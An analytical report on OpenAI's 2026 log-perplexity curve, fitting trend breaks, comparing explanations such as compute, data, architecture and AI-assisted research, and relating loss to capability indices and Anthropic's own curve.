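### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, responded to the chart by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would fall where on its vertical axis. OpenAI chose the labels after it knew what each model could do. With 13 released models and no rule for which abilities count as important, it could have put different labels in different places and told an equally neat story.

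One OpenAI forecast comes close to an exception. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI used much smaller models to predict how well it would do on a set of short programming problems, and the forecast was accurate. But the test was already known, and the smaller models were trained in a similar way to GPT-4. It would have been far harder to predict that a loss of 0.76 would bring solutions to famous open problems, and there is no sign that anyone did.

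The objection is compatible with the more modest claim that models with lower loss tend to be more able. Someone can expect the next model to be stronger without knowing what it will be able to do. But the objection does weaken the forecast for 0.68 to 0.70, because "transformative" is vague and reinforcement learning will keep improving in the meantime. New abilities would probably appear by the time a model reached 0.70 even if the lower loss contributed little to them. OpenAI could make the forecast more informative if it publicly listed unsolved tasks now, with the loss at which it expects a model to solve each one.

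Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are not very worried about the missing link between perplexity and specific abilities. They see it as a problem for deciding when to limit perplexity, and they think AI companies should slow down now. Their answer works for readers who share that view. A company that wants to keep going until a dangerous ability is close would need to know the loss at which that ability will appear, and the curve doesn't show that.

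## Measuring and explaining the faster fall in 2026

OpenAI's curve bends downward in 2026, and a common way to put a number on a bend is to fit two straight lines that meet at a break date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham did this for the 13 released models:

$$L(t) = \begin{cases} L_0 - r_1\,(t - t_0) & \text{before the break} \\ L_0 - r_2\,(t - t_0) & \text{after the break} \end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is the release date in years, $t_0$ is the date of the break, $L_0$ is the loss at the break, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the yearly rates of fall before and after it. In the published fit, the break comes in February 2026. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's internal model; including it would have made the second line steeper.

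The "seven times" figure depends on how the trend is fitted. Other methods give ratios from roughly 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news article about METR's work.

### How much 13 points can support

The individual values are public, so anyone can repeat the fit. The rows below METR's use ordinary least squares with release dates rounded to the month. The last two rows keep the break in February 2026.

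| Fit | Fall per year before the break | Fall per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's published fit | 0.022 | 0.156 | 7.1 |
| Same break, monthly dates | 0.022 | 0.145 | 6.7 |
| Break in December 2025 | 0.020 | 0.122 | 6.2 |
| Break in April 2026 | 0.024 | 0.179 | 7.6 |
| Without GPT-3.5 | 0.012 | 0.157 | 13 |
| Without the two Astra models | 0.022 | 0.109 | 4.9 |

Leaving out GPT-3.5 nearly doubles the ratio. GPT-3.5 is the only model before GPT-4, and the drop between the two is about three times as large as the whole fall over the next 33 months. Without GPT-3.5, the early line is almost flat, and dividing by its near-zero slope makes the ratio large and unstable. The difference between the two rates is steadier, staying between about 0.09 and 0.16 a year in every row.

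The ratio also depends on the Astra models. A fit made in August 2026, before their release, would have shown a clear acceleration but a ratio of only about 5. The break date is uncertain too, since December and April fit almost as well as February.

The evidence for the bend itself is stronger. A single straight line through all 13 points leaves about four times as much squared error as two lines do. A parabola, which would represent steady acceleration, fits only slightly better than the single line because it can't match both the early drop and the late one.

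Separate regressions on the eight models up to GPT-5.2 and the five after it give a rough idea of the uncertainty. The 95% interval for the rate of fall is about 0.01 to 0.036 a year for the earlier models and about 0.10 to 0.20 for the later ones. Even comparing the top of the earlier interval with the bottom of the later one, the later fall is nearly three times as fast.

That calculation treats the models as independent, which probably overstates the evidence. A company can continue training one base model and release it again under a new version number, so the five points after the break may come from only two or three separate pretraining runs. The analyst also picks the break after seeing the data, which makes any break look more convincing than it should. The points are enough to establish that this measure fell much faster in 2026, but not to distinguish a ratio of 5 from one of 10,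 or to show whether the fall was still speeding up in November.

### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

The fall is surprising because the kind of scaling law that OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's loss predicts the opposite. With the minus sign in the exponent written out, it is:

$$L = c + aC^{-b}$$

As before, $C$ is the training computation and $c$ is the irreducible loss. Since $a$ and $b$ are positive, only the second term shrinks as $C$ grows. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies that term by $10^{-b}$, so it falls by the same fraction each time but by a smaller amount.

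The example below uses invented constants: an irreducible loss of 0.60, an initial removable loss of 0.30, and $b = 0.1$. Each step then leaves 79% of the removable loss.

| Computation | Removable loss | Total loss | Removed by this tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.900 | |
| 10 | 0.238 | 0.838 | 0.062 |
| 100 | 0.189 | 0.789 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.150 | 0.750 | 0.039 |
| 10,000 | 0.119 | 0.719 | 0.031 |

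The fourth step reduces the loss half as much as the first and takes a thousand times as much additional computation. So if a company multiplies its computation by the same factor every year, its loss curve will flatten.

The curve can steepen only if computation grows by a larger factor each year or OpenAI gets more out of each operation. Researchers often combine the two into "effective compute". If a new training method reaches the same loss with a third of the computation, effective compute has tripled.

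With the example's constants, effective compute would have had to roughly double in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then grow about 340-fold in the 11 months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If the irreducible loss is 0.40 instead of 0.60, the second factor drops to about 20 and the first stays around 2.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true constants, so neither 20 nor 340 is an estimate of what OpenAI did, but the two periods differ greatly either way. The flat stretch needs explaining as much as the fall, because a doubling in nearly three years is remarkably little for a company that was buying chips and improving its methods throughout.

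### How soon a model could reach 0.70

Pachocki bases his window for new transformative abilities, 0.68 to 0.70, on an extrapolation from recent progress, in the passage that Manheim quotes, but the passage gives no date. METR's two rates give very different dates for OpenAI's internal model, which was at 0.732 in November 2026:

| Assumed fall per year | Time to 0.70 | Time to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
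| 0.156, the rate after the break | about 2½ months (early February 2027) | about 4 months (late March 2027) |
| 0.022, the rate before the break | about 1½ years (spring 2028) | nearly 2½ years (spring 2029) |

These calculations divide the remaining distance by a rate. For example, 0.732 − 0.70 = 0.032, and 0.032/0.156 is 0.205 years.

Neither row is a forecast. The faster rate comes from five models released within nine months, and a scaling law predicts that it will slow unless effective compute keeps growing extremely fast. If the irreducible loss is close to 0.68, the last few hundredths could take a very large amount of compute, and if it is above 0.68, no model can reach that level. The slower rate comes from a period when OpenAI's main products mostly used cheaper base models, so it probably understates how fast the company can lower the loss when it tries.

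The starting point also mixes two kinds of date, because METR's lines describe models at release and the internal model had not been released. At the faster rate, released models would go from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to 0.70 in about April 2027 and 0.68 around the end of May. The internal model is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra, which is a little over two months of progress at that rate. If OpenAI releases it about two months after GPT-6.2 Astra, it will fall on the existing line and won't be evidence of further acceleration.

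### More computing power

The date of a break does not identify its cause, especially when a company changes several things at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes the same difficulty with an earlier acceleration in capability scores. Reasoning models arrived within a few months of heavier reinforcement learning and much greater use of computation when answering, so the effects of the three are hard to separate. One of Epoch AI's four metrics showed no acceleration. The main capability indices also show no break matching the 2026 one in OpenAI's loss.

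Computing power is the simplest possible explanation for the faster fall. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, discussed it in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Astra was the first model OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, according to 卜's Chinese summary of the interview, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*.

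*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article in Transformer, cites an analysis of leaked data by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The later H100 is about three times as fast. If OpenAI trained Astra for the same length of time on 100,000 chips at least as fast as the H100, it used at least 12 times as much computation as it did for GPT-4.

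This is a rough figure. Astra's chips may be newer and faster than the H100, which would raise it. But Brockman also said a lot of the computing power went into safety and alignment, and "training" can include reinforcement learning, which does not lower the pretraining loss. So OpenAI could have used much less computing power for pretraining than the number of chips suggests.

Transformer also explains why OpenAI might have held back on pretraining before 2026. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of about $10^{27}$ operations, a hundred times the size of GPT-4's, would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments, and Josh You thought it would have been "pretty irresponsible" to tie up so many for months. OpenAI instead released GPT-5,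 which Epoch AI estimates used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's researchers expected pretraining computation to grow again with GPT-6 and exceed GPT-4.5's. They made this prediction about a year before OpenAI published its curve, so they could not have fitted the prediction to the bend. Josh You did not expect a training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP before 2027, and Astra would be far below that size if it used 12 times as much computation as GPT-4.

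A larger cluster fits the timing of the Astra step well, since that drop of 0.045 was the largest of the year. It less obviously explains the earlier part of the fall, because loss had already dropped by 0.060 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, before OpenAI had trained a model on more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI may have increased the size of its training runs in stages, but it has not published how much computation it used to train any of these models.

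### Better algorithms and data

OpenAI could also have found ways to get a lower loss from the same computation, as developers regularly do. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of the usual pace. Epoch AI finds that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at around 3 times a year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4 times.

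Steady gains at that pace produce a smooth curve, so they can't explain a sudden bend. OpenAI would need to have found one unusually good improvement, or several good ones at about the same time. A better data mixture is a plausible candidate because changing it can affect a whole model at once.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much such changes matter. They took a public model recipe and a public collection of training text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined reduction of about 44 times over six years, or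 1.9 times a year.

Those training runs were very small, using at most $10^{19}$ operations. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to also learn from mediocre text. They also think better model designs may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, because they prevent failures such as unstable weights or running out of memory. A test on small models would miss most of that benefit.

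They used benchmarks because they didn't consider it fair to compare losses on one fixed text when the models had learned from different data. OpenAI's chart makes that kind of comparison on company code, so we can't tell from it whether the loss fell because of better algorithms or a larger share of code in the training data. Testing the models on ordinary prose as well would help separate the two.

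### A new architecture

Press reports have suggested that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes each token through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. A looped transformer passes the token through the same layers several times, which gives the model more computation per token without adding weights.

Such a change could lower the loss considerably and would make the model more expensive to run. That fits Astra's higher price, but the price is poor evidence of any particular design, because an ordinary larger model would also cost more.

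A bigger problem is that if looping first appeared in Astra, it can't have lowered the loss of GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These models account for 0.060 of the 0.127 fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra. A new architecture could explain much of the step in September, and perhaps why the loss kept falling afterwards, but something else must have started the faster fall.

### Research done with AI's help

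AI models now help develop their successors by writing code, running experiments and suggesting improvements. This could shorten the time between advances in pretraining. If the effect were large enough, the faster fall in OpenAI's curve might be an early sign of AI speeding up its own development.

The best public estimate comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's progress, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

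Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that growth in Anthropic's training computation did not speed up over the same period. This makes it more plausible that AI contributed, although METR also thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. Davidson concludes that additional research labour can speed up progress, at least up to a point, even without faster growth in computing power.

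OpenAI's sevenfold ratio compares the rate at which loss fell with the rate in an unusually flat baseline period, so it does not show that research accelerated sevenfold. METR's estimate for Anthropic, by contrast, measures capabilities. If research at OpenAI had become twice as productive, that alone would probably have increased the annual fall from 0.022 to about 0.044. The remaining 0.11 a year would need another cause.

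The dates do not fit this explanation very well either. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, so much of the research behind its pretraining must date from 2025, when AI systems were weaker. Help from AI should also build up gradually as the models improve. AI is more likely to have contributed to the later models than to have caused the break.

Pachocki said that an avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that he doesn't think it has already happened. He knows how OpenAI made its recent gains, so the date he gave is weak evidence that AI-assisted research was not the main cause of the faster fall in 2026.

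Patel and Han report a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could test many improvements to training data by training a small model with each one. If better data has been the main source of progress, AI could speed up a large part of pretraining research soon after it can run such experiments unsupervised. However, Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, meaning text that models generate for training. If synthetic data is a poor replacement for human text, progress from data could stall even with many automated researchers.

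### Recovery after two stalled years

The LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. In this account, OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Once it solved the problem, it applied the accumulated improvements together and made several larger runs in quick succession, with computing power not previously used for pretraining. The curve would then be steep because two years of progress appeared in less than one.

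gw cites a description by Brockman of Spud, the code name for an OpenAI model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The timing fits GPT-5.5, which came out in April and was the first model to get clearly below GPT-4.5's loss. For the two stalled years, gw links to a newsletter by SemiAnalysis and calls OpenAI's failure to scale up "common knowledge".

Both pieces of evidence are second-hand, and a company's president has an obvious reason to describe a new model as the result of years of work. But they agree with other evidence from before the chart was published. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati had reported in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* that improvement in OpenAI's underlying models appeared to be slowing. The shortage of GPUs in 2025 gives a reason for the delay.

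The timetable is also plausible. According to gw, outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three to four months. About five or six months passed between Spud and the model that gw thinks solved the Navier–Stokes problem, either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. That is enough time for another large run, especially if OpenAI started it before the previous one finished.

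A rough calculation supports this explanation. With the constants from the scaling example, going from GPT-4's 0.913 to GPT-6 Astra's 0.783 requires about 210 times as much effective compute. With an irreducible loss of 0.40, it requires about 19 times as much. By the earlier rough estimate, Astra's hardware provided 12 times GPT-4's computation. Over the three and a half years between the two releases, efficiency gains of 1.9 times a year multiply to about 9, and gains of 3 times a year to about 47. Multiplying these by the hardware increase gives 110 to 560 times as much effective compute.

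Ordinary progress over the whole period could therefore account for Astra's loss, without any sudden discovery. The inputs are uncertain and the efficiency estimates come mostly from benchmark performance, so this only checks whether the explanation is possible, but it passes that check easily. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year, more slowly than the 0.073 drop in the single year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

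OpenAI lowered the loss with a larger model, GPT-4.5, during this period, so calling the whole period a failure to scale up is too strong. Transformer quotes You's view that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. If so, the model was not good enough to justify its cost. The period was still a stalled one, in large part for economic reasons.

gw doesn't claim that the explanation is certainly true, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out. That seems right. It explains the flat stretch and the fall together, while a new architecture or AI-assisted research explains only the fall. It also includes much of what the computing-power and algorithm explanations say, since the recovery consists of larger runs and better methods. AI may have made the recovery faster.

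### Data that would separate the explanations

If the steep fall is a recovery, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has applied its accumulated improvements and put its spare computing power to use. The rate might then be close to the average since GPT-4, 0.041 a year. At that rate, the internal model's successors would reach 0.70 in about nine months and 0.68 in about fifteen. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, the fall should stay steep or become steeper as the models improve. The next three or four base models should help distinguish these explanations, provided that OpenAI does not switch to smaller ones again.

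If OpenAI published the computation used to train each model, readers could immediately draw the chart Raschka asked for, with training computation on the horizontal axis. That chart would separate the effect of larger training runs from the effect of better methods, data or architecture. OpenAI would also have to state each model's size, because a small model trained for a long time can use as much computation as a large one trained briefly.

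That chart could not show whether the faster fall came from a sudden discovery or a backlog of earlier ones. To tell these apart, OpenAI could train small models with the methods and data it had in each year since 2023, using the same amount of computation for each, and measure their loss on the code sample. Under the recovery explanation, the small models' loss would fall steadily through 2024 and 2025, while the released models' loss stayed flat. A sudden improvement in 2026 would point to a new method or a change in the data. OpenAI probably has many of these results already, because developers routinely test new methods on small models before using them in a large run.

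Even this would not show how much of the research AI had done. OpenAI would need to record which improvements came from its models and estimate how much longer its staff would have taken to find them. Other companies' curves offer a partial check, because AI-assisted research should speed up progress at every company that uses it heavily, while a recovery from OpenAI's own difficulties should appear mainly in OpenAI's curve.

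## Relating log-perplexity to what models can do

Researchers had studied how perplexity relates to ability well before 2026. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2023) examined this link in OPT, a family of open models from Meta with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. They used checkpoints from throughout each model's training to compare a small model late in its training with a much larger one that had reached the same perplexity earlier.

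"Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales" tested models on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench to measure in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt alone. Perplexity predicted the results well, regardless of model size. It also predicted the models' behaviour better than their size or the amount of computation used to train them.

The paper suggests a possible reason. At a given perplexity, models of every size were making most of their progress on much the same tokens. So the models seem to learn things in roughly the same order, and perplexity shows how far each has got. But perplexity is an average, so it can hide a specific fault. Early in training, all the models gave rising probability to sentences that were grammatical but false. The small models stayed at that stage, while the larger ones eventually learned to give such sentences lower probability.

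These were nearly ideal conditions for loss as a measure, because the models came from one family and had no reinforcement learning.

Pachocki favors perplexity partly because it saturates slowly. According to 机器之心, he also values it because it sums up broad ability in one number and because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning starts. Measuring it that early is useful if reinforcement learning carries risks of its own, because the developer can take precautions first.

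### How the capability indices work

Testing the link across very different models takes a measure of ability that doesn't saturate quickly either. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines its benchmarks through item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Epoch AI gives a common form of it for a related index of mathematics benchmarks:

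$$P(\text{model } i \text{ answers question } j \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With $a_j = 1$, a model 2 units above the difficulty answers correctly 88% of the time, and one 4 units above it 98% of the time. A benchmark of such questions barely separates those two models, but a harder benchmark can separate them more clearly, and the method puts both benchmarks on one scale.

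The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI scaled its mathematics index to match ECI by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Those two models came out 14 months apart, which gives some sense of what 20 points means. But a point near 170 may not represent the same amount of progress as a point near 130.

Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI. It combines public and internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary of the method. The two scales agree on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but diverge at higher scores. Claude Fable 5.1 has 174.6 points on AECI and, as Lee reports, 164 on the public index. So it isn't safe to subtract a score on one scale from a score on the other.

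### Kaplan's counterexamples

In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside the same models' AECI scores. The figures below come from 机器之心. A Japanese news article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the same values for the first four models. The last column is this report's addition.

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI | Writes out its reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
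| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | no |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | no |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 | yes |

From GPT-4o to o3, AECI rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, but its AECI is 12 points lower. Of these four older models, GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but only the third-highest AECI.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's code. (Claude 3.6 is the usual name for an updated version of 3.5.) Their AECI scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The larger gain came with 3.7, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering. Techkoll reports Kaplan's conclusion that large-scale reinforcement learning made models much more capable with almost no change in loss,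 so loss doesn't capture much of what makes models capable.

That is right about finished products, but comparing GPT-4.5 with o3 is a slightly unfair test of loss, because o3 had extensive training in reasoning and GPT-4.5 did not. GPT-4o is a better comparison, since neither it nor GPT-4.5 writes out its reasoning before answering. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss of the two and is ahead by 10 points. Some of that gain may have come from nine more months of work on later training, but Pachocki would expect a difference in this direction.

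Anthropic's most recent data also give some evidence that lower loss goes with greater capability. In both August and September 2026, the company had an internal model with a loss 0.010 to 0.012 below that of a model it released the same month. The internal model's AECI was higher both times, by 1.2 and 4.4 points. An internal model from November had a loss 0.012 below that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, and an AECI 6.9 points higher. In the first two cases, comparing models from the same month removes only some of the effect of general progress in later training, since a released model has usually been finished for longer and its later training may be older too.

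In the table, the same fall in loss doesn't always come with the same gain in AECI. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and AECI rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have come with a gain of about 50 points. The actual gain was 27, even though later training presumably improved as well.

### How scores rise while the loss stays put

OpenAI measures the loss on the base model, so it leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. The task also differs from answering a benchmark question. When a base model predicts OpenAI's code, it has to assign a probability to each token straight after reading the preceding text, with limited computation per token and no way to make notes. A reasoning model answering a benchmark question can write thousands of tokens, read its intermediate results and correct mistakes before it answers.

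Suppose a problem takes six steps. A model that has to answer immediately might get it right 5% of the time, because it has to do all six steps at once. If it writes the steps out and gets each one right 97% of the time, it gets the answer right $0.97^6$, or about 83%, of the time. Both results can come from the same weights, with the same loss on any fixed text.

Base models don't use this option well on their own. They sometimes write a sound chain of reasoning, but they also imitate the other ways people write about problems, including giving up. Reinforcement learning changes how often each of these happens. If a base model solves a hard programming problem in 2 of 100 attempts, the developer can reward those two and make the approach behind them more likely. After many rounds, the model might succeed 60 times in 100 without having learned much new about programming.

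Even if OpenAI tested the finished model on its code sample, the loss would probably not be lower. Reinforcement learning rewards any program that works, and there are usually many. Log-perplexity measures how much probability the model gives to the exact program an engineer wrote. A model that has learned to write clean code with thorough error handling could become worse at predicting a hurried engineer's script.

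### Two trend breaks that don't line up

Two capability indices, ECI and METR's own METR Capability Index (MCI), have no trend break at the time of the early-2026 bend in OpenAI's curve, according to Techkoll's account of a METR research note from 5 December 2026. If loss and ability were closely linked, the indices should have a corresponding break. The MCI appears in the November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

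OpenAI's models show no break on their own either, so mixing companies can't be the only reason for its absence. Lee gives GPT-5.6 Sol 162 points on the public index and GPT-6 Astra 166. GPT-5 has 150, so OpenAI gained 16 points in the 13 months to September 2026, or about 15 a year, compared with 16.6 a year in Epoch AI's trend for the best models from any company. Over those 13 months OpenAI's loss fell by 0.110, after falling by only 0.020 in the previous 29 months.

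The indices do have a break, but it came about two years earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, accelerated by 40% that October. Both dates roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning, though OpenAI's loss hardly changed that year.

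AECI rose faster during the flat stretch than afterwards. It gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, or 24 a year, and 27 points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 17 a year.

Epoch AI's estimates are too uncertain to rule out a modest acceleration in 2026. Its estimate for Gemini 3 Pro is 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If progress had become a quarter faster in February 2026, the best models would have been only about 3 points higher by November than without the speedup, which is less than the width of that interval. A doubling would have added 12 points, which would have been noticeable.

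The LessWrong user nostalgebraist separates the timing by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. The 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's models, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, so the two accelerations did not compound to bring the frontier to four times its original pace.

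nostalgebraist suspects that both breaks have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. METR, by contrast, thinks AI's help with research probably caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. The suggestion is attractive because it needs only one explanation for two similar events, and AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first. It has a weak spot in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could already reason in February 2025, well before Anthropic's break. nostalgebraist would have to say that the scale of the training mattered more than the first use of the method, and Anthropic has not published that scale. If the suggestion is right, the largest accelerations in measured ability so far came from a stage of training that log-perplexity can't detect.

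### METR's explanation: output tokens

In the METR note on the mismatch, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich propose that models differ both in the quality of their base model and in how well they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while it works on a task. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores even when log-perplexity barely changes. ECI and MCI both let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores fully reflect this skill. The balance between the two factors has varied over time among OpenAI's models.

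A hypothetical example shows how this could hide a break in the trend. Suppose better base models added 1 point to OpenAI's index score in 2025 and 9 in 2026, while better use of tokens added 15 and then 7. The total is 16 points in both years, so the index would show no change in pace, even though the trend in loss would change dramatically.

METR calls this a possible explanation and published it as a note, a format it uses for unfinished research updates. Notes get less review than METR's reports and don't necessarily represent its views. Techkoll's account doesn't mention any test of the hypothesis.

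The AECI figures make it more plausible that one source of progress slowed down just as the other sped up, which might otherwise seem too much of a coincidence. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI gained 24 points a year with practically no help from a lower loss. Since o3, it has gained 17 a year from all sources combined. So if the lower loss contributed anything, the gains from other sources must have slowed. They could also be expected to slow because Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a jump in performance, which a company can make only once, as well as a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. OpenAI may also have moved computing power from reinforcement learning to pretraining, which would have directly slowed one source of progress and sped up the other.

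Kaplan's article says that models with lower loss can do more without written reasoning, which is what METR's hypothesis would lead one to expect.

The WeirdML V2 index offers less direct support. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Of the four measures in Epoch AI's study, it was the only one that showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived, possibly because models can gain less from extra work under these limits. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break reliably. Limiting attempts is also different from limiting output tokens.

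METR could test the idea more directly by limiting every model to the same small number of output tokens and recalculating the index. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should stay fairly flat until the end of 2025 and then climb steeply, rather than rise at a steady pace throughout.

One possible explanation is that the improvement in loss is partly specific to code, so a broad index dilutes it. Lee's figures for GPT-6 Astra, 170 points on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, don't obviously fit this. Another possibility is that the indices have trouble measuring the strongest models. The full title of the report by Kinniment and colleagues ends with "and are getting harder to measure", and an index without enough hard tasks would tend to miss an acceleration among those models. But METR's hypothesis has the advantage of also explaining 2024, when scores accelerated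 and the loss did not, whereas a shortage of hard tasks in 2026 can't account for that.

### Ivanov's study of open-weight models

Outsiders can't separate the two sources of progress in OpenAI's models as they can for open-weight models, because they can't run OpenAI's base models. Ivanov included every reasoning model with a public ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. That left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

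He measured each base model's log-perplexity on nine datasets of web text, code and miscellaneous material, all newer than anything the models could have trained on, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a linear formula:

$$\text{ECI} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 L + \beta_2 t$$

$L$ is the base model's corrected log-perplexity and $t$ is the finished model's release date. The important coefficient is $\beta_2$, the number of points by which a model would outscore one with the same perplexity released a year earlier.

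Ivanov estimates that open-weight models improved by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%, so lower perplexity accounts for roughly half of the improvement at the open-weight frontier.

The formula explains 90% of the variation in the scores, which is impressive for two variables and supports the view that loss carries information about ability. The wide range of model sizes makes it easier to separate perplexity from date. Small and large models came out in the same months, so their perplexities differ for reasons other than date. If every model had been the largest its developer could build, perplexity would have fallen steadily with time, and the two would have been very hard to separate.

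Still, 19 models is a small sample, and they aren't fully independent because several come from the same developers. Simple changes to the method made little difference to the estimate. More drastic ones, such as using only one developer's models, moved it further, but 52% stayed within the error bars every time. It is a pity that the DeepSeek model is missing, because its base model had the lowest loss when *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* compared several developers' models.

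The release date is also a proxy for everything besides perplexity that changed over those 18 months. Better reinforcement learning is the natural interpretation, but developers may also have become better at preparing models for the particular benchmarks in ECI. Some may have trained on text from stronger closed models, which would raise their scores but isn't an option for the leading companies.

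Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models, especially if companies cap perplexity and have to find all their improvements elsewhere. The sample also contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump that came with the switch to reasoning. Close to 100% of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4o and o3 came at fixed perplexity.

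## Comparing OpenAI's curve with Anthropic's

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December 2026, as part of Kaplan's reply to Pachocki. It starts with Claude 1 and ends with three internal models that Anthropic had not released. 机器之心 lists these values:

| Month | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
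| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 |
| August 2026 | internal model | 0.238 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| September 2026 | internal model | 0.231 |
| November 2026 | internal model | 0.225 |

Two of the months are earlier than the models' public releases. Claude 3 Opus came out on 4 March 2024 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The full version name of Claude 3 Opus contains a February date, so Anthropic may have dated its models by version rather than by release. The September date for Fable 5.2 could also be a mistake in the article.

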